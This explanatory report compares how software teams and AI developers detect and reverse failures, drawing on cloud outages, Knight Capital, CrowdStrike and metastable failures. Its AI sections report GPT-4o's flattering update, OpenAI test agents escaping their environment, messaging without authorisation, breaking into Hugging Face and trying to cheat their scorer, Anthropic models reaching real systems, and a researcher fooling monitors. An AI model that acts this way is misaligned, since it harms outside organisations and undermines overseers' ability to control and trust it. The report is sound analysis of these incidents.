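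Software is a favourable test of people's ability to reverse course, partly because it fails so often. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) report in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* that one Microsoft service, which runs AI models for customers, had 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. At that pace its engineers would deal with about 300 in six months, which is roughly the number of nuclear crises leaders would have to survive to show that the risk in each is below 1 percent.

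Computers also log when a fault begins, when an alarm goes off and when service returns, so researchers don't have to rely on retired officials' memories. Teams can often roll back a bad change. Engineers take turns on call, train for failures and work from written repair guides.

If teams with these advantages still notice failures late or fail to undo the damage, people who face rarer and less reversible dangers should be wary of expecting to do better. But incident records show how well teams performed and seldom how well they expected to, so they are mainly a guide to how much confidence would be justified.

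### How quickly teams notice

Large services rely on monitors, programs that raise an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. One Microsoft monitor opens an incident if more than 4 percent of requests fail over an hour. At the service Ranganathan and colleagues studied, automatic alarms caught 115 of the 156 incidents (74 percent) before a customer reported them.

Monitors work less well for new kinds of service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than monitors noticed 38.3 percent of the incidents in services built on generative AI (AI that produces text or images), compared with 13.7 percent in other services.

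Some AI failures are hard for a program to recognise because they produce no errors. In 14.5 percent of the serious AI incidents, the model ran normally but gave poor answers, or a content filter let through harmful text or blocked harmless text. A monitor that counts failed requests cannot catch these problems, and users were often the ones who reported them. Microsoft had also adapted many of its AI monitors from ones designed for other services, and almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

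The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms, which made up 11.0 percent of the incidents they reported, against 3.8 percent elsewhere. Making a monitor more sensitive usually catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. The AI services' monitors caught fewer real faults and raised more false alarms, so it is more likely that they were a poor fit than that engineers had deliberately made them more sensitive.

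Established products also have gaps in detection. For *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), Supriyo Ghosh and three colleagues studied 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, the video-meeting and chat service. According to Andrey Satarin's slides summarising the study (2023), detection worked as it should in 52 percent of the cases. It failed for a known reason, such as a faulty or missing monitor, in about 36 percent, and in the rest the reason was unclear. Code bugs caused 70 percent of the incidents that had no monitor.

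Teams take much longer to notice someone who is hiding. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins and measures *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024, and learned of it from someone outside in the rest.

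These figures probably understate the problem, because they can't include intruders whom nobody has found. Some spies who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time the victims discovered the intrusion, they could no longer see how it began.

### From noticing to repair

After an alarm, someone has to work out what is wrong, and in a company with hundreds of teams the case may first go to people who can't fix it. These misrouted cases are the closest thing to wrong diagnoses that large studies count. *DeepTriage* (2020) found that engineers rerouted nearly a third of the incidents that customers reported at a large cloud provider, many of them more than twice. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites an earlier finding that misrouting can delay a repair up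 to tenfold.

Alarms from monitors are more likely to reach the right team because they usually identify the part that is failing. In Chen and colleagues' study, 90.7 percent of the incidents that monitors detected went to the right team at the first attempt. Good monitoring therefore shortens response time by helping teams both notice a warning sign and agree on what it means sooner.

Repair times vary widely. *Failure Analysis of Big Cloud Service Providers Prior to and During Covid-19* (2022) looked at failures of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services between 2018 and 2020. The companies fixed about half of them within five hours and 80 percent within ten, but one Microsoft failure lasted 120 hours. At the AI service that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, a quarter of the serious incidents took longer than about 32 hours from onset to repair in April 2025, and longer than 49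 hours in May. Some of these cases could wait for office hours, so customers did not necessarily lose service for that long.

Chen and colleagues could publish repair times only on a scale that hides the actual hours. On that scale, AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units to repair, about 70 percent longer than the 0.65 units for other incidents.

In 30 percent of the Teams incidents, engineers lost time even after they had found the cause, because of poor instructions, slow deployment or manual steps.

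Rollback was the most common remedy for the Teams incidents, at 22.4 percent, and was much faster than repairing the code or settings by hand. Engineers can often roll back a change before they understand the fault. Code bugs, and failures in other services that Teams depended on, took the longest to detect and repair, as Wang, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Microsoft's own summary of the study.

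Newer tools may be cutting these times. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps engineers diagnose failures in a large computing infrastructure. Among several thousand incidents, the median time from detection to repair was about a third as long when engineers used the agent. But the engineers chose when to use it and may have used it more often on easier problems, so the agent may explain only part of the difference.

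### When the reversal makes things worse

In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On the morning of 1 August, one of its programs began making trades that nobody wanted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

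The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had written new code for a trading scheme starting that day, and this code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

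When marked orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted shares already traded, without retesting Power Peg. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

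Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails included the program's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the server at no loss. But Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them, or used them to diagnose the problem once trading had begun.

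Knight's senior staff noticed at the market opening that a huge position was building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that would stop the trading. The screen staff were watching didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

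The engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the marker, so these orders now triggered Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

It was reasonable to suspect the newest code, since recent changes cause many failures. In the Teams study, rollback fixed 47 percent of the faults in settings. But restoring an old version is safe only if the rest of the system still works with it, and at Knight the meaning of the marker had changed. Disconnecting the program from the market would have worked without any diagnosis, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

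Unlike most incident records, the SEC's order also includes evidence of what people believed beforehand, and it shows overestimation in Moore and Healy's sense. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's safeguards and concluded that they met the SEC's rule on market access, but it had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Eight senior employees later signed a report believing that the firm complied, and the chief executive believed it too.

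Knight could also have learned from a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm took steps to prevent that particular mistake but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### When the harm outlasts its cause

A team can withdraw a bad change quickly and correctly and still be too late. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file of new detection rules that crashed computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

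This was a fast response by the standards of the cloud studies, but the file had already crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected version. Technicians had to start these computers in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of the affected software was running again by 29 July, ten days later. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days.

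Once a computer had loaded the file, CrowdStrike could no longer repair it remotely. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't received it yet. To save the others, CrowdStrike would have had to notice the fault in the few minutes before they loaded the file, or send it to a small number of customers first. It had previously sent this type of file to everyone at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages.

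The faulty file was small and CrowdStrike knew exactly what it had changed, so slow diagnosis and reluctance to act don't explain the damage. A company that measures how long it takes to withdraw a change, but not how long it takes to undo the effects, will think it recovers faster than it does.

### When the failure disables the tools for repairing it

On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a new service to collect measurements of its computers, partly to detect failures better. The computers work in large groups called clusters, each with a control system that assigns the work and that engineers use to make changes. The new service caused every machine in a cluster to send demanding requests to the control system, and the control systems of most of the large clusters broke down.

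OpenAI had tried the change on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the overload occurred only in clusters above a certain size. The effects were also slow to appear. Machines keep temporary copies of entries from the directory they use to find each other, and they continued to work from these copies after the control system had failed. By the time the copies expired, the change had reached clusters throughout the company.

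Alarms went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, three minutes before customers were affected. Engineers identified the cause within minutes and knew they had to remove the new service. But they needed the control system to remove it, and the control system was too overloaded to accept their commands. To regain access, they simultaneously made clusters smaller, blocked requests to the control system, and gave it more computing power. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products did not fully recover until 7:38 p.m.

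In this case the team noticed the failure, diagnosed it and decided what to do, and the rollback itself would have been simple. The plan failed because the repair depended on the part that had broken. American command centres in the 1970s had a comparable weakness, because they might not have survived a limited nuclear war.

Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, have begun to deliberately attack backups as well. Kutscher reports that they delete copies from cloud storage and attack the systems that manage a company's other computers, so that the victim has to pay or rebuild. A company that has practised recovering only from accidents may lose its backups along with the original files.

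### When the system stays down after the trigger is gone

Engineers usually try to repair whatever started a failure, but this doesn't help in a *metastable failure*, because the overload has begun to sustain itself. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, and Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*.

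In the slides for their paper, Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.

1. Some other program interferes with the service and cuts its capacity to 600. This is the trigger.
2. The service can't keep up, so requests wait too long and fail.
3. The customers' programs automatically send the failed requests again. The load climbs from 700 to 1,400.
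4. The interference stops and capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests go on failing and the programs go on repeating them.

The service is now healthy but remains overloaded, and it would stay that way even if engineers removed every trace of the original fault.

Whether this can happen depends on how much spare capacity the service has. Let *C* be its normal capacity. Let *w* be the largest factor by which repeated requests can multiply the load, and *v* the largest factor by which an overload can reduce capacity. Huang and colleagues show that the service always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below

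*C* / (*w* × *v*).

In the example, *C* is 1,000, *w* is 2 and *v* is 1, so the service is safe below 500 requests a second. At 700 it is vulnerable, although it would seem to have plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day.

A vulnerable service recovers by itself if engineers remove the trigger while the total load is still below 1,000. That gives them until the load has grown from 700 to 1,000, a factor of about 1.43. If repeated requests build up steadily and would double the load in ten minutes, the engineers have a little over four minutes. Huang and colleagues describe them as being "in a race" with the feedback loop.

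Stronger measures still work after that deadline. The engineers can turn customers away until fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second, or they can add capacity. In more than 55 percent of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers cut the load directly. But this means refusing service to people who could otherwise have got through, and engineers who don't understand the loop will find it hard to know how many to refuse. If they cut too little, they see no improvement and may conclude that they chose the wrong remedy.

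Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 such failures at 11 organisations. The failures most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, over a decade were of this kind. The researchers had to use their judgment where reports lacked detail. The failures they found are a small minority of all incidents, but the type is clearly over-represented among the worst outages.

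On 7 December 2021, AWS was adding capacity as planned when a hidden software fault caused a surge of traffic on its internal network. Connections failed, programs retried, and the retries caused more connections to fail. The outage lasted 9.3 hours and disrupted airlines, payment systems and household appliances.

A larger failure began shortly before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October 2025. Two automatic processes at AWS interfered with each other and left an empty entry in the directory that programs use to find DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Engineers traced the fault in about 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m.

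Meanwhile, another AWS system had lost its temporary claims on many of the physical servers on which customers rent computing power. It has to renew these claims regularly and could not do so without the database. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that claims expired before it could finish, which created more work. AWS said its engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 they began limiting the incoming work and restarting machines, and by 5:28 the system had renewed all its claims. Customers could not start new machines normally until 1:50 in the afternoon, over 11 hours after AWS had repaired the original fault.

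Google Cloud had a milder failure of this kind on 12 June 2025, when a rule with blank fields crashed a program that checks customers' requests around the world. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered quickly, but recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in Google's large Iowa region, where so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed.

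Companies could avoid these failures by running their systems with far more spare capacity, but that is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a fast temporary store answers nine out of ten requests, the same database can support 3,000. But if the store fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database, ten times what it can handle. An operator who expects to recover quickly is more willing to accept that risk, just as a government that overrates *s* is more willing to take risks.

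### The failures nobody hears about

Collections of outages make software teams look worse at catching and undoing failures than they are. Companies usually release a change to a few machines first and compare these with the rest, which stops most bad changes from spreading. These changes never become outages, so studies of outages seldom include them. Chen and colleagues point out that Microsoft's automatic tools also repair some problems before customers notice them.

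The incidents that do get through are mostly small. Of the 156 that Ranganathan and colleagues examined, 96 percent affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses through which customers reach a model. In 48 percent, engineers only had to watch until the problem went away. Like a crisis that ends without anyone backing down, those cases are little evidence of whether the team could have stopped a problem that kept growing.

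Spare capacity can make recovery automatic. Huang and colleagues mention a database that was running at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity when it suffered a severe overload and a surge of extra work. It recovered by itself once the trigger was gone, and the incident lasted about ten minutes.

Releasing a change in stages catches a fault only if the fault appears during one of the stages. Google released the faulty code behind its June 2025 outage region by region, starting two weeks before the outage, and nothing went wrong because no rule had yet made the code run. The rule that triggered it then spread around the world within seconds. OpenAI's test cluster was too small to reveal the overload. Both companies had taken a sensible precaution and could easily have read the absence of problems as proof that the change was safe.

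### What carries over to nuclear crises and AI

These failures can also happen outside software. Any organisation can collect warnings that nobody has the job of reading, as Knight did with its 97 emails and as American officers did in 1962 with the missile test at Vandenberg. It can set a limit but have nothing in place to enforce it. A leader can also reverse the wrong thing because a crisis leaves no time to find out what started it.

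The crisis of July 1914 roughly resembled a self-sustaining software failure. By the end of the month each army was mobilising because the others were, so settling the original quarrel would no longer have been enough, much as restoring the directory was not enough for AWS. The comparison can't show how often crises behave this way, but it suggests that leaders should plan how to interrupt the loop as well as how to settle the dispute.

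Software teams' success rates carry over much less well to escalation. These teams have made thousands of attempts and learned within hours or days whether each remedy worked. Most of their failures lose money and time but leave the company able to try again, whereas nobody can undo the destruction of a city. AI lies between the two. A developer can replace a model on its own servers with last month's version, but it can't recall a model that other people have downloaded or undo what a model has already done outside the company.

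Even in software, experience helps least with the rarest failures. Bronson and colleagues write that nothing in the past points to the possibility of a metastable failure, and that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS) reports that engineers can't find the weaknesses that lead to these failures by testing unless they first narrow down where to look. A team that is rightly confident about ordinary faults, having undone a thousand of them, may therefore have almost no basis for confidence about a metastable failure.

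Software teams also rarely face an opponent. When a server fails, nobody is hiding the errors or deleting the backups, and everyone in the company wants it repaired. Detection is much slower when there is an opponent, taking days or months. Intruders are also getting faster. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group that does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which leaves a person almost no time to read the first alarm before the second group arrives.

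The figures for intruders are probably the better guide to a nuclear crisis, because a rival government has reasons to conceal its preparations and to interfere with the other side's communications. An AI model that fails by accident is like a faulty server, and its developer can learn from the cloud companies' experience. An AI agent that worked around its limits and hid that it had done so would be closer to an intruder, with the added difficulty that the company had already given it access to the network.

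## What happened when AI developers had to notice and reverse a problem?

AI developers that run models on their own computers have most of the advantages that cloud teams have when something goes wrong. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases in which it had to use those advantages, one in April 2025 and one in July 2026. In both cases, people at OpenAI had noticed something odd before the harm began, but the company carried on.

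### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, a fault that AI developers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and those who got the update seemed to like it. Some staff who tested the model by talking to it said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release checks didn't include a test for it.

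OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in an A/B test, overruling human testers who felt a vague unease. People often like flattery, so a test of what users liked was a poor way to detect it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thinks helped cause the problem, so the A/B test probably shared a bias with the training it was meant to check. The human testers provided a more independent check, much as different kinds of sensors did for American officers during the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980.

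The release was complete by Friday. OpenAI watched how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports.

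Once OpenAI recognised the fault, it reversed the update competently, first with a quick partial fix and then with a complete one. But ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), so the fault reached a great many people in a few days. The rollback couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

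### Seven weeks of signs

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on these models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

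The first signs had come during training in May. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging between agents, and other cases of agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the messaging or understand its significance.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were misusing an internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the agents' task was to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked normal. In Wohlstetter's terms, the test produced noise that could hide a signal.

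The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before the alert. They kept it for more than a week, until their heavy use made the service break down late on 4 July. Responders found the compromise on 5 July while they were restoring the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online.

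OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The restart is the clearest sign of overconfidence in this case, although OpenAI hasn't published what the people who approved it expected. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the model still had the habits it learned in training. That training took place during the weeks when agents could message each other and reach the internet, and OpenAI later found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. Cloud engineers face a comparable problem when an overload continues after they remove the fault that started it.

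The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Within 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked so that they could cheat it.

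Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its findings to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July.

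Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible for the incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *What happened*, an analysis of the incident for policymakers, warns that victims who can't identify an AI attacker may blame the wrong party and escalate. This mistake would be much more dangerous if the victim were a government in a crisis.

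### How long the reversal took

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere and cut off the agents' access to the service they had misused.

Removing the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models had ended, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family that they had overlooked, so their report that all work had ended had been wrong for six days.

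Each delay belongs mainly to one of the steps in pulling back:

| Period | Length | Cause of the delay | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to 5 July | About 6 weeks | One team's observation did not alert the people handling incidents | Recognising the sign |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Staff advised letting the test continue | Deciding to act |
| 5 to 20 July | 15 days | The first repair did not keep the agents contained | Making the action work |
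| 8 to 19 July | 11 days | Monitoring did not alert staff to the renewed activity | Getting a readable sign |
| 16 to 20 July | 4 days | OpenAI did not connect Hugging Face's disclosure with its own tests | Recognising the sign |
| 19 July | 5½ hours | Staff investigated before stopping the first runs | Deciding to act |
| 20 to 29 July | 9 days | Staff had to find every version of the models | Making the action work |

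The fifth step also failed. The harm to Hugging Face passed the point of no return on 11 July, before OpenAI had recognised the danger.

OpenAI had more than six weeks to act after the first sighting, 14 days after the June alert, and six days after it found the compromise on 5 July. When staff decided to stop the test, they halted the first runs within hours and blocked the test everywhere by the next day. So most of the avoidable delay came from failing to understand the signs or deciding not to act on them. As in the Cuban missile crisis, people in different parts of the organisation had pieces of information that nobody had put together.

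Those signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, stopping a test after each one would have been very disruptive, and the advice on 27 June was less careless than it looks now. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then staff had found a serious compromise and had strong reason to ask what else the agents had done.

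The timeline also rests mostly on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) and Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how the company had detected and handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their findings. OpenAI had little reason to invent missed warnings, so the ones it admits to are probably real, but there may have been others. *What happened* mentions two second-hand claims: media reports that OpenAI had been warned about its training methods, and an anonymous insider's statement that related incidents had been happening for some time.

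### Would an earlier alarm have been enough?

OpenAI makes two claims about monitoring. One concerns safeguards it already used in its products, including an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system checks the reasoning that models write out as they work, known as their *chain of thought*, for signs of misconduct.

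Both claims are believable, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the newly installed system benefited from the same work, its success on this incident overstates how well it would catch an unfamiliar one.

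OpenAI had a reason to leave its safeguards off, since a filter that blocks hacking would defeat a test of hacking ability. But a monitor that only alerted staff could have run without affecting the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate, noting that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

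A day's warning would probably have been enough if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, but it would not have helped if they had responded as they did on 27 June, when they had two weeks and let the test continue. OpenAI therefore now also expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer have to prove there is a danger before stopping, but the rule will also interrupt harmless work, and they may be tempted to relax it after enough false alarms.

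OpenAI intervened earlier with a different model, which it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company noticed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Its earlier tests had also missed these problems, so success depended on noticing them in use and being willing to stop. Limited access probably helped, because a pause disrupted fewer people and the model had fewer chances to do harm.

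### What METR had expected

METR had considered similar dangers two months before the attack. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it studied internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One concern was a *rogue deployment*, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

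The events of July partly fit these expectations. Once OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July, it uncovered the agents' activity and connected it to Hugging Face within about a day. The agents could not prevent the shutdown. OpenAI's two earlier investigations are less reassuring. The first did not lead to a halt, and in the second OpenAI found a serious compromise but did not learn how much the agents had been working together. The comparison is also inexact because OpenAI had started these agents and knew they were running, though it had not permitted what they did.

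METR's finding about detection applies once a company is actively looking, and doesn't cover how long the company will take to start. Anyone who took it to mean in May that developers would notice a large group of misbehaving agents in time would have been too confident.

METR also tested monitoring by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to get past monitoring in the same way, because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

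This supports OpenAI's decision to monitor its agents' reasoning more widely. Before the incident, the company had focused this monitoring on agents doing internal coding work and given less attention to research such as the ExploitGym tests.

### Anthropic checks its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic began the search on 23 July 2026 and stopped all such tests that day, after finding records in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding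 between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. Once Anthropic looked, it decided within hours, so recognising the problem again took much longer than acting on it.

When the models saw signs that their targets were real, an older one continued its attack, while the newest stopped once it concluded that it had reached a real company's system. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. In a later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. According to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Meta reported a similar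 case in early August.

### A last clear warning or a contained incident?

OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". People disagree about how reassuring the response was and whether the next warning will be as clear.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, fears that this may be the last clear warning. Writing for herself, not METR, she argued in late August that the agents had focused on fooling an automated scorer and had not tried very hard to hide from people. More capable agents might do both, and companies might conceal embarrassing incidents. She thought that within six months agents could probably set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Developers might then see no clear sign of the problem until most of the time to act had passed.

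Others can argue that the response worked once it began. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, let outsiders examine more than a thousand records, and locked away the models. The attack did not affect its customers' data. Anthropic then found and reported its own cases, and expressed "cautious optimism" that better monitoring, tighter controls and continued work on the models' behaviour could overcome this type of risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its AI development for two weeks in August, but told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to this incident.

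The conditions were also unusual. According to Veiga, some observers stress that people had disabled some of the guardrails. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents with achievable tasks and normal safeguards would probably have behaved better. But developers need to know what new models can do, so they will keep testing them with safeguards off, and some of these conditions will return with each stronger model.

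It is also unclear how much of the attack people stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they did not know why so many had ended then. Some of the danger may have passed without anyone pulling back, as it can in a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's alert came from the agents' attacks on its own systems, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to find out.

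Cotra's six-month forecast runs until February 2027, so it can't be judged yet, and it rests on her judgment of how quickly agents will improve. Her worry about detection has firmer support. OpenAI and Anthropic both missed agents that were making little or no effort to hide from human investigators, and agents that tried to hide would presumably be harder to catch. The disclosures have made developers look more carefully, which may partly offset that difficulty. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *What happened* adds that no outside rule determines when a developer must halt a dangerous test, so the company running the test would still have to make the choice OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June.

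## Do AI developers' plans for stopping hold up?

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop a hacking test while they still knew little about what the agents were doing. To make such decisions in advance, the largest AI developers have written down which abilities should make them strengthen their safeguards or stop. They also release models gradually, hoping to learn from small failures before large ones happen.

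### Deciding in advance and learning from use

An if-then commitment resembles the loss limits that brokerage customers set before they start trading. A developer chooses the capability threshold while calm, before the revenue from a particular model depends on the choice. It might promise not to release a model that can help an ordinary science graduate make a biological weapon until filters reliably block such help.

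This works only if a test detects the ability before the model becomes dangerous, so the test needs a safety margin. Anthropic's original 2023 policy measured *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and to leave a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the danger. If a model becomes dangerous at 24 units, the alarm should go off at 4. A model tested at 3.9 units would not set it off, but the next test would come by 15.6 units, well short of 24.

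The calculation can only be as accurate as the estimate of where the danger begins. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

Gradual release doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous. It works well for faults like the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed within days, but much less well for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the first visible failure might be the epidemic itself.

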